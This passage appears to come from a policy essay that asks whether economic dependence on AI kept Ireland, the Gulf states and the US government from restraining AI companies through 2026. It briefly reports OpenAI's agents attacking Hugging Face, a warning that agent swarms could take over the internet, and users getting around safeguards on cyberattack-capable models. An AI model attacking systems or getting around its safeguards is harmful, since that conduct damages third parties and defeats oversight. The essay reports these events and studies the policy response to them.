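The regulator had a reasonable defense. It was applying a new law to some of the world's richest companies, and Irish courts would have overturned a carelessly prepared fine. It counted many complaints as resolved because the companies had settled them. In the data transfer case, it had proposed ordering Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, which threatened the business far more than a fine did. Only four of the 47 regulators involved objected to the lack of a fine. In the two cases of January 2023, the board also found violations that the Irish drafts had not, so part of the increase in the fines reflects a legal disagreement.

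Those arguments explain the delays better than they explain the fines. Ireland's proposed fines were too low in every case in the table, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes have been too high. Luxembourg, another small country that attracts multinationals with favorable taxes, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, when Ireland was still proposing to fine WhatsApp tens of millions. The fines go to the Irish treasury, so a regulator concerned only with immediate revenue would have set them high. The low proposals could reflect concern about the companies' future investment, but they could also reflect a cautious legal culture. No document has come to light in which a minister asked for leniency.

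Ireland's data protection regulator has since imposed large fines without the European Data Protection Board forcing it to. It fined LinkedIn €310 million and Meta €251 million in late 2024, and TikTok €530 million in May 2025. The other regulators raised no objections. The Irish regulator may have become stricter, or it may have learned what the board would accept. In 2025 the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of three data protection commissioners, which revived suspicions that the regulator is lenient with technology companies.

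The same regulator has also restrained AI directly, though to protect privacy rather than safety. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after the regulator said Google had given it too little information. In 2024 the regulator took X to court for training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. Meta paused similar plans at the regulator's request and resumed them a year later.

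Ireland's electricity authorities have been tougher still. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and from 2021 the grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections, provided that the data centers supplied enough of their own generating capacity. Ireland limited the physical growth of an industry it depends on because it was short of power, which suggests that a government will restrain an important industry when the alternative is blackouts at home.

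### The Gulf states and American chips

Saudi Arabia and the UAE approach AI as investors. Oil provided about 60% of Saudi government revenue in 2024, and income from AI is still tiny by comparison. Like France with Mistral, they mostly have future income to protect, but they are staking far more money on it.

MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi founded in 2024, has bought stakes in OpenAI and in Musk's xAI. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is building a data center complex for OpenAI with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. The complex is the first part of a campus meant to reach five gigawatts. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi has trained the Falcon family of models. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a company, Humain, to build data centers and develop Arabic-language models.

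All this depends on American technology. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare the arrangement with twentieth-century oil concessions, but note that foreign oil companies came to the Gulf to buy a resource the host countries had, whereas AI companies come to sell them one. An oil exporter could eventually nationalize its wells, but if the UAE seized a data center, it would still need the next generation of Nvidia's chips.

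The United States has used its control over exports of advanced chips to set conditions. It began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for the Gulf in 2023 because it feared China would obtain them. G42 then agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 under an agreement that both governments backed, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

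These conditions mainly govern who can access the chips. Checks on customers have some safety value because they might also stop a terrorist group from renting computing power. But the conditions do not require G42 or Humain to test models for dangerous abilities, and they do not limit the size of the models either company may train.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had set few rules of their own by the end of 2025. The UAE issued a charter of AI principles in 2024 and Saudi Arabia published ethics guidelines, but neither had a binding law on the most powerful models. G42 and the institute behind Falcon signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. G42 later published a plan for managing severe risks that resembles what SB 53 requires, but no law compels G42 to follow it.

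In the Gulf, the people who would enforce a rule on AI companies also run the companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs both G42 and MGX. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who governs Saudi Arabia, chairs Humain. This arrangement combines promotion and supervision even more closely than the Dutch economics ministry did at Groningen. Either man could stop a dangerous project quickly and on his own authority. A prince in his early forties who expects to rule for decades also has more reason than an elected minister to care about a disaster ten years away. But if he decides to take the risk, no court, parliament or newspaper in his country is likely to stop him.

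### Who can overrule a dependent government

Ireland had the most effective outside check. The European board raised Ireland's fines on technology companies, and the EU's highest court made Ireland take €14 billion from Apple. Being overruled can even benefit a dependent government. Ireland had fought for Apple until the last appeal, so the company had little reason to punish it for the result. A minister who privately favors a strict rule may also welcome being able to blame Brussels for it.

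The checks on California's government come mostly from inside the state. The governor could veto SB 1047, but he could not stop an elected attorney general from suing OpenAI, and a judge will decide the case. An outside authority makes restraint more likely only if it has less to lose from it than the government it overrules. The regulators who overruled Ireland came mainly from countries that received little of the tax these companies paid there. The federal government has its own stake in the AI boom through the stock market and economic growth, and it may oppose restraint in California, since federal officials have tried to override state AI laws.

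Nobody in the Gulf states can overrule their rulers, but the United States can cut off technology they need. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe how quickly access can end. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. The American government could use the same power to demand safety tests in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. So far, it has used its control over chips in the Gulf mainly to keep those chips away from China.

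European lawmakers seem to have learned from the Irish cases. Their later laws on the largest online platforms and on general-purpose AI models gave the main enforcement powers to the European Commission, which collects no corporation tax from the companies it supervises.

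## The United States government, 2025 to 2026

The US federal government can do more to restrain AI than any other government, because the leading developers and chip designers and most of the large data centers are in the United States. Its dependence on the industry is harder to see than Korea's because it comes more from share prices than from output. A president who follows the stock market may therefore believe the country depends on AI far more than someone who looks at GDP would.

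At least four motives other than economic dependence could explain what the US government has done since January 2025. Officials may fear that China will overtake the United States, may have given in to lobbying, may distrust companies that ask for regulation, or may believe on principle that government should leave technology alone. Dependence and these other motives often lead to the same decision, so the most informative decisions are those where they would lead to different ones.

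### Chip sales to China for a share of the revenue

Soon after taking office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight, and six months later his administration published a plan for faster AI development with less federal scrutiny, as Garekar recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). His policy on chips was less consistent. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license. In August Trump let the sales resume after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue. In December he allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the revenue.

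The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licenses. In January 2026 the administration got around both bans by imposing a 25% import tariff on AI chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

These payments gave the Treasury a small direct stake in chip sales. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, partly because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. A 15% share of that is $7.5 million. If H200 sales reached $20 billion a year, the government would collect $5 billion, or about 0.1% of federal revenue. The wider economy also had little at stake, because Nvidia had customers elsewhere for nearly every advanced chip it could get.

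The administration argued that competition with China, normally a reason to refuse the sales, was a reason to allow them, because Chinese developers who rely on American chips would not build up a Chinese supplier. That may be right for a weak chip such as the H20, but is less convincing for one that would substantially increase the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. Lobbying explains the decision better. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pressed Trump for months to reopen the Chinese market, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, vocally supported looser controls, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

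### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Another attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in the autumn. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them.

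The federal government may have objected to state AI laws because it feared they would slow the industry and national growth, but the other explanations fit equally well. Large AI companies and their investors had lobbied for a single federal standard, and officials argued that fifty sets of rules would help China. The order was also partly ideological, since it stated that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

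The Senate's vote is harder to explain by economic dependence on AI. Both senators from California, whose budget relies more on AI share prices than any other state's, voted to let states keep their AI laws. However, senators rarely like to take powers away from their own states, so the vote may be weak evidence of their views on AI.

The White House continued to press the states after the order. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had urged Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to change AI bills, and that people familiar with the talks saw this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills. No major developer is based in either state, so the officials were probably more concerned about the precedent the two bills would set than about their direct cost.

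Belief in small government does not explain this campaign well, because conservatives who hold it usually want to leave such matters to the states. Conservatives were also divided about AI itself. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) described several conservative coalitions competing for Trump's attention. The quoted phrase in the title came from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

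### The order Trump dropped and the order he signed

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. OpenAI soon had a model that could match it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how the White House, which had been committed to staying out of the industry's way, began preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

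Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order that Trump planned to sign on May 21. It would have created a voluntary program for companies to give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the program. Trump called off the signing at the last minute, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that."

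TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, says that Sacks phoned the president to stop the executive order. Sacks had already left his post as AI adviser, but he passed on the industry's concern that the order might be too burdensome. The White House had split into three camps, one of which wanted light regulation so that American companies could compete with China.

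Twelve days later, Trump signed a weaker version. Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that companies may share a new model with the government for up to 30 days before its wider release, a third of the time in the May draft. The companies also help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, so that organizations such as hospitals and power companies can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Several agencies were to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers.

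Economic dependence is a poor explanation for rejecting a voluntary program, because a company that found 90 days too long could have declined to take part. Trump might have feared, as Sacks's allies did, that a voluntary review would later become compulsory. But the economy depended on AI just as much on June 2 as on May 21, so dependence cannot explain why he changed his mind in between. It could at most explain why both versions placed so little burden on the industry.

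### The ban on two Anthropic models

Later in June the government imposed its only compulsory limit on AI models in this period, the license requirement for foreign users described earlier. It feared that users could get around the safeguards that kept Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from helping with cyberattacks. The requirement led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. Garekar reports that the restriction lasted a couple of weeks and that officials relied on export-control law because the country had no AI safety law.

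The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks publicly objected, reminding Trump that the president's own strategy for winning the AI race was to favor innovation and warning, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

The ban is evidence against any claim that the United States is too dependent on AI to restrain it. The ban was binding, took effect quickly and was at least partly intended for safety. It also cost the country little, though it was expensive for Anthropic. Even a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would lose only $1.9 billion, or about 0.006% of American GDP, if all its revenue stopped for two weeks. Anthropic was still a private company, so the ban could not crash its share price on a stock exchange.

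Competition with foreign powers explains why the directive targeted foreign users. Hostility toward Anthropic may explain why it received an order while OpenAI received a request. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk about three months earlier, after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A change of personnel may also have contributed. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) found that influence was shifting that month from Sacks and his ally Sriram Krishnan to a broader group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

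### A summer of private planning

In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Trump said he might impose further controls, Semafor reported. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for tools that would make it possible to slow AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The White House met AI companies on August 4 to discuss a framework for voluntary testing (Gioino, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, 2026). Many details stayed confidential, according to Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards. The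 government had therefore already done much of the preparation when the companies asked for help in September.

The administration was also considering limits on Chinese AI models, many of which anyone can download and run. Huang led the opposition to limits on such open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by The Decoder, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, so it gains when good models are free and many companies use them, while a developer that charges for its models has the opposite interest.

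### The developers ask for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. A few days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with his own warning about the threat to humanity.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within about an hour, although his company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening, though he said the details needed work. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also indicated agreement, according to Garekar.

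Companies could carry out some parts of Amodei's plan alone, but other parts needed governments. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that outside evaluators would get offices, badges and laptops at each company so that they could monitor its safety work as closely as an employee could. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

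For the rest, Amodei wanted the American government and other democracies to help the leading developers agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He also proposed agreements with China and other authoritarian states, in order of difficulty:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests for dangerous abilities before any country's developers release a model
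- a speed limit on AI that can build improved versions of itself
- a substantial slowdown of all AI development, or even a pause

The companies needed the government partly because of antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly might count as one. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the companies would have nobody to ask for such a waiver in Europe.

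Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would require a waiver. Even before any ruling, the lawsuit gave the companies a good reason not to start coordinating without official permission.

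### What the companies stood to gain

The largest AI developers asked for more limits, and the government refused. Simple accounts of lobbying assume the opposite, that an industry asks for fewer limits and a captured government grants them. The episode is less strange if one considers separately what the developers and their suppliers would gain.

Suppose two developers each spend $40 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with each other. If only one halves its spending, it falls behind and loses customers. If both do, each saves $20 billion and neither loses customers to the other. A coordinated slowdown could therefore raise the developers' profits even if AI were perfectly safe, much as a joint quota on memory chips could raise the profits of Samsung and SK hynix. Nvidia and the other suppliers would lose up to $40 billion in orders a year.

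Huang accordingly opposed the slowdown and, Garekar reports, has dismissed the risks of AI as overblown. On September 14, while Huang was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, Trump joined him by phone for about five minutes and called the developers' concerns "a hoax."

Sacks suspected the developers of "regulatory capture," which happens when companies use regulation to protect themselves rather than the public. Rules with fixed costs can serve this purpose because they burden smaller competitors more. A required testing program that costs $100 million a year would take 0.5% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $200 million. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar objection from outside Trump's circle. He told Amodei that a few commercially aligned companies from one country should not write the rules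 under an antitrust waiver.

In posts quoted in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026), Sacks challenged the developers to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suggested that they really feared product-liability suits. He had a point about outside evaluators, since no law prevented the developers from using them. But he ignored the antitrust problem, and a company that slows down alone may only let a less careful competitor take the lead.

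The developers' actions offer some evidence of sincerity. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which delayed a large payday for its investors and employees. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale that autumn, so Amodei's call for restraint cost his company less. But Altman might have had other reasons for the delay, and Anthropic had to warn investors about AI risks whatever Amodei believed.

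### The president's refusal

On September 13, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him about the slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. He said guardrails were possible, but that unnamed "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he gave no details of any rules he might accept. The next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to ABC7 New York's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them.

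Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave the same reason as Trump and said the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into regulation. Their argument is a serious one, because a slowdown that applies only to American companies lets others catch up, which is leakage in the simple cost-benefit model.

But concern about China explains only part of the refusal. Amodei had accepted the same constraint, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. For example, if American developers are six months ahead, they can spend three extra months on safety work and still be ahead. Trump neither argued that the lead was too short for this nor offered a smaller slowdown. A president mainly worried about China might also have asked whether Xi Jinping would accept limits on both countries. In late September, Trump said that AI should stay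 "exactly where it is." *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) found that his position contrasted even with Xi's.

Trump had also not treated China as the overriding danger when he let Nvidia sell the H200 there. Refusing to slow American developers while letting Nvidia sell better chips to Chinese ones makes little sense as a plan to stay ahead, but it is a sensible way to keep the AI industry growing.

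On September 18 The New York Times reported a different reason for the refusal. According to Raw Story's summary, *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), insiders told the newspaper that Trump feared any pause in AI-driven growth could send the wider economy into a slump. They saw his combative public statements as a sign of anxiety about the markets. According to the summary, Sacks was especially influential, and Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Trump directly that losing ground to China mattered more than domestic safeguards.

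This is the most direct evidence that dependence affected an American decision, but it is secondhand. The insiders were describing what they believed was on Trump's mind, and Raw Story, a news site hostile to him, was summarizing the Times article. Its summary is also unreliable on at least one point. Raw Story says the order Trump dropped in May would have required government checks of new models, whereas Fortune describes the testing as voluntary.

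Other reporting makes the account plausible but does not confirm it. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration expected AI to help deliver the economic growth Trump had promised. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already said in December 2025 that Trump was betting his presidency and his party's future on fast, lightly regulated AI expansion.

### How much growth was at stake?

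We can weigh Trump's reported fear against the benefit of a slowdown using the simple model, in which the disaster costs 150% of a year's GDP. A slowdown that ended the boom and cost the country all of the 0.6% of GDP that Furman attributes to AI would still be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of disaster by at least 0.4 percentage points. Amodei's proposed slowdown would have cost much less, because AI development would have continued.

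A stock market crash would make the slowdown cost more. If the crash destroyed $20 trillion of household wealth, the estimate Ramzanali cites, and households cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar lost, a common assumption, spending would fall by $600 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. The slowdown would have to reduce the yearly chance of disaster by 1.2 percentage points to justify that loss. Someone who took Amodei's warning seriously might still accept the loss, but someone who thought the warning was a hoax would not accept even a small fraction of it.

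Trump's fear for the economy is therefore hard to separate from his disbelief in the danger, since each makes it easier to refuse a slowdown and the fear may encourage the disbelief. The midterm elections, then seven weeks away, gave him another reason to refuse, because a fall in share prices would have hurt his party immediately, while most of the benefit of a slowdown would have come after the vote. Robinson and colleagues' model of oil politics predicts this kind of impatience in a politician who may soon lose power.

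*Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites a poll in which 74% of Americans said they did not trust AI executives, and notes that Trump's approval rating had fallen to a record low. Data centers were also unpopular. A president who cared only about votes could have supported a slowdown that the industry was requesting, and blamed the companies if share prices fell.

### The accord of September 29

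Eleven days after the report in the Times, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of safety standards at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says the standards cover independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access. Trump promised to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. At the same event, he backed building data centers rapidly despite opposition from nearby residents, and said technology companies would contribute to the communities where they built them.

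The accord is voluntary. Its signatories called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026), and Trump compared it to a constitution. Basu summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord sets no limit on the rate of progress, the main thing Amodei had wanted the government's help with.

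The companies' promises will be hard to check. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had warned two weeks earlier that independent audits would remain under the companies' control until the companies published firm commitments. The government's ability to check them is also in doubt. By early November, staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and this raised concerns about their independence. The Dutch regulator at Groningen had a similar weakness because it belonged to a ministry that wanted the gas.

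With the accord, the developers could show that they had acted, Nvidia could expect its orders to continue, and Trump could claim progress on safety without frightening investors. Economic dependence on the AI industry could explain such a deal, but so could lobbying by the whole industry.

### The election and the market fall

On November 5, two days after the Democrats won Congress, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% to 24,315. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026).

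Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the fall to investors' worries that AI companies would struggle to finance their plans, that the returns would disappoint, and that the new Congress would slow the construction of data centers. Only the last worry is about government restraint. The figures imply that the index had already lost more than half of the 12% before November 5, so the election cannot have caused all of it. The largest fall also came on the second trading day after the vote, whereas investors reacting only to the result would have sold most heavily on the first.

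Basu gives a reason investors might have worried even without an election. By one analysis, the largest cloud companies' spending on AI since 2024 exceeds the revenue from it by almost $1 trillion. These companies need sales to grow quickly, and a delay that would hardly matter to a profitable industry could lead lenders to stop waiting for that growth. That makes Trump's reported fear more reasonable than Furman's small estimate suggests, but it also means the market could fall without any safety rule.

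A month later, on December 4, the index had not recovered and stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026). In mid-November, within two weeks of the worst day for technology shares in a year, the administration was willing to require licenses for more exports of advanced chips. The licenses may have cost Nvidia little, and their purpose was probably security rather than AI safety, but a government simply protecting share prices might have been expected to loosen its rules to reassure investors.

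### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

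| Proposal | Main sponsor or support | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm that models cause unintentionally; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

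The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei requested in September, and it goes further by making developers liable for harm to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, which may be too late for the dangers Amodei expected within a year of his essay.

Schiff represents California, the state with the most tax revenue to lose, yet his bill would require government approval for every advanced model. Like the attorney general who sued OpenAI, he does not have to balance the state's budget. Sponsoring a bill is also easier than enacting one. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills when the new Congress meets in January. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

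All three proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main task is to promote American business. The department also decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China in return for the government's share. If Congress wants to keep safety decisions separate from revenue, as Norway did with oil in 2004, an independent agency would be a better choice.

### Which facts favor dependence?

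A fact is evidence that dependence played a role only if the fact would be less likely without that dependence. The table shows how well each motive alone predicts the main federal decisions.

| Decision | Dependence | China | Lobbying | Distrust of developers | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China for a share of revenue | Weakly | No | Yes | No prediction | Partly |
| Pressure against state AI laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | No prediction | Partly |
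| Dropping the voluntary review in May | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Banning two Anthropic models in June | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Refusing the slowdown in September | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Nvidia's voice counted most | Yes | Yes |
| Signing a voluntary accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

By itself, Trump's refusal of the slowdown is therefore weak evidence of economic dependence, because every motive in the table could have produced it. The same is true of his statements about China, Sacks's accusations and the campaign against state laws. All of these would be just as likely if AI were a tiny part of the economy but had important military uses and well-connected investors.

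The insiders' account in the Times is some evidence that dependence on the AI industry drove the decision. China already gave Trump a respectable public explanation, so people close to him had no obvious need to invent a less flattering one about the stock market. If such a report would appear 50% of the time when fear for the economy drove the decision and 20% of the time when it did not, someone who began with even odds should consider dependence 2.5 times as likely as not. These percentages are guesses, and officials who had lost an argument with Sacks might have wanted to make the president look frightened.

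Trump openly promoted data centers just before an election in which they were unpopular, which is also some evidence that he thought the economy needed them. But lobbying could explain this too, since the industry was spending heavily on politics.

Perhaps the most telling fact is that each federal measure cost the economy little. The May draft and the June order were voluntary, the ban on Anthropic's models lasted two weeks, and the September accord did not limit the pace of development. China, distrust and ideology each explain some of these choices, but they give no particular reason why every measure cost so little. Economic dependence on the industry does, as does lobbying by companies that wanted to keep growing. Distinguishing between the two would require records like those the Dutch inquiry had on Groningen, showing what ministers and officials wrote to one another when they weighed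 safety against money.
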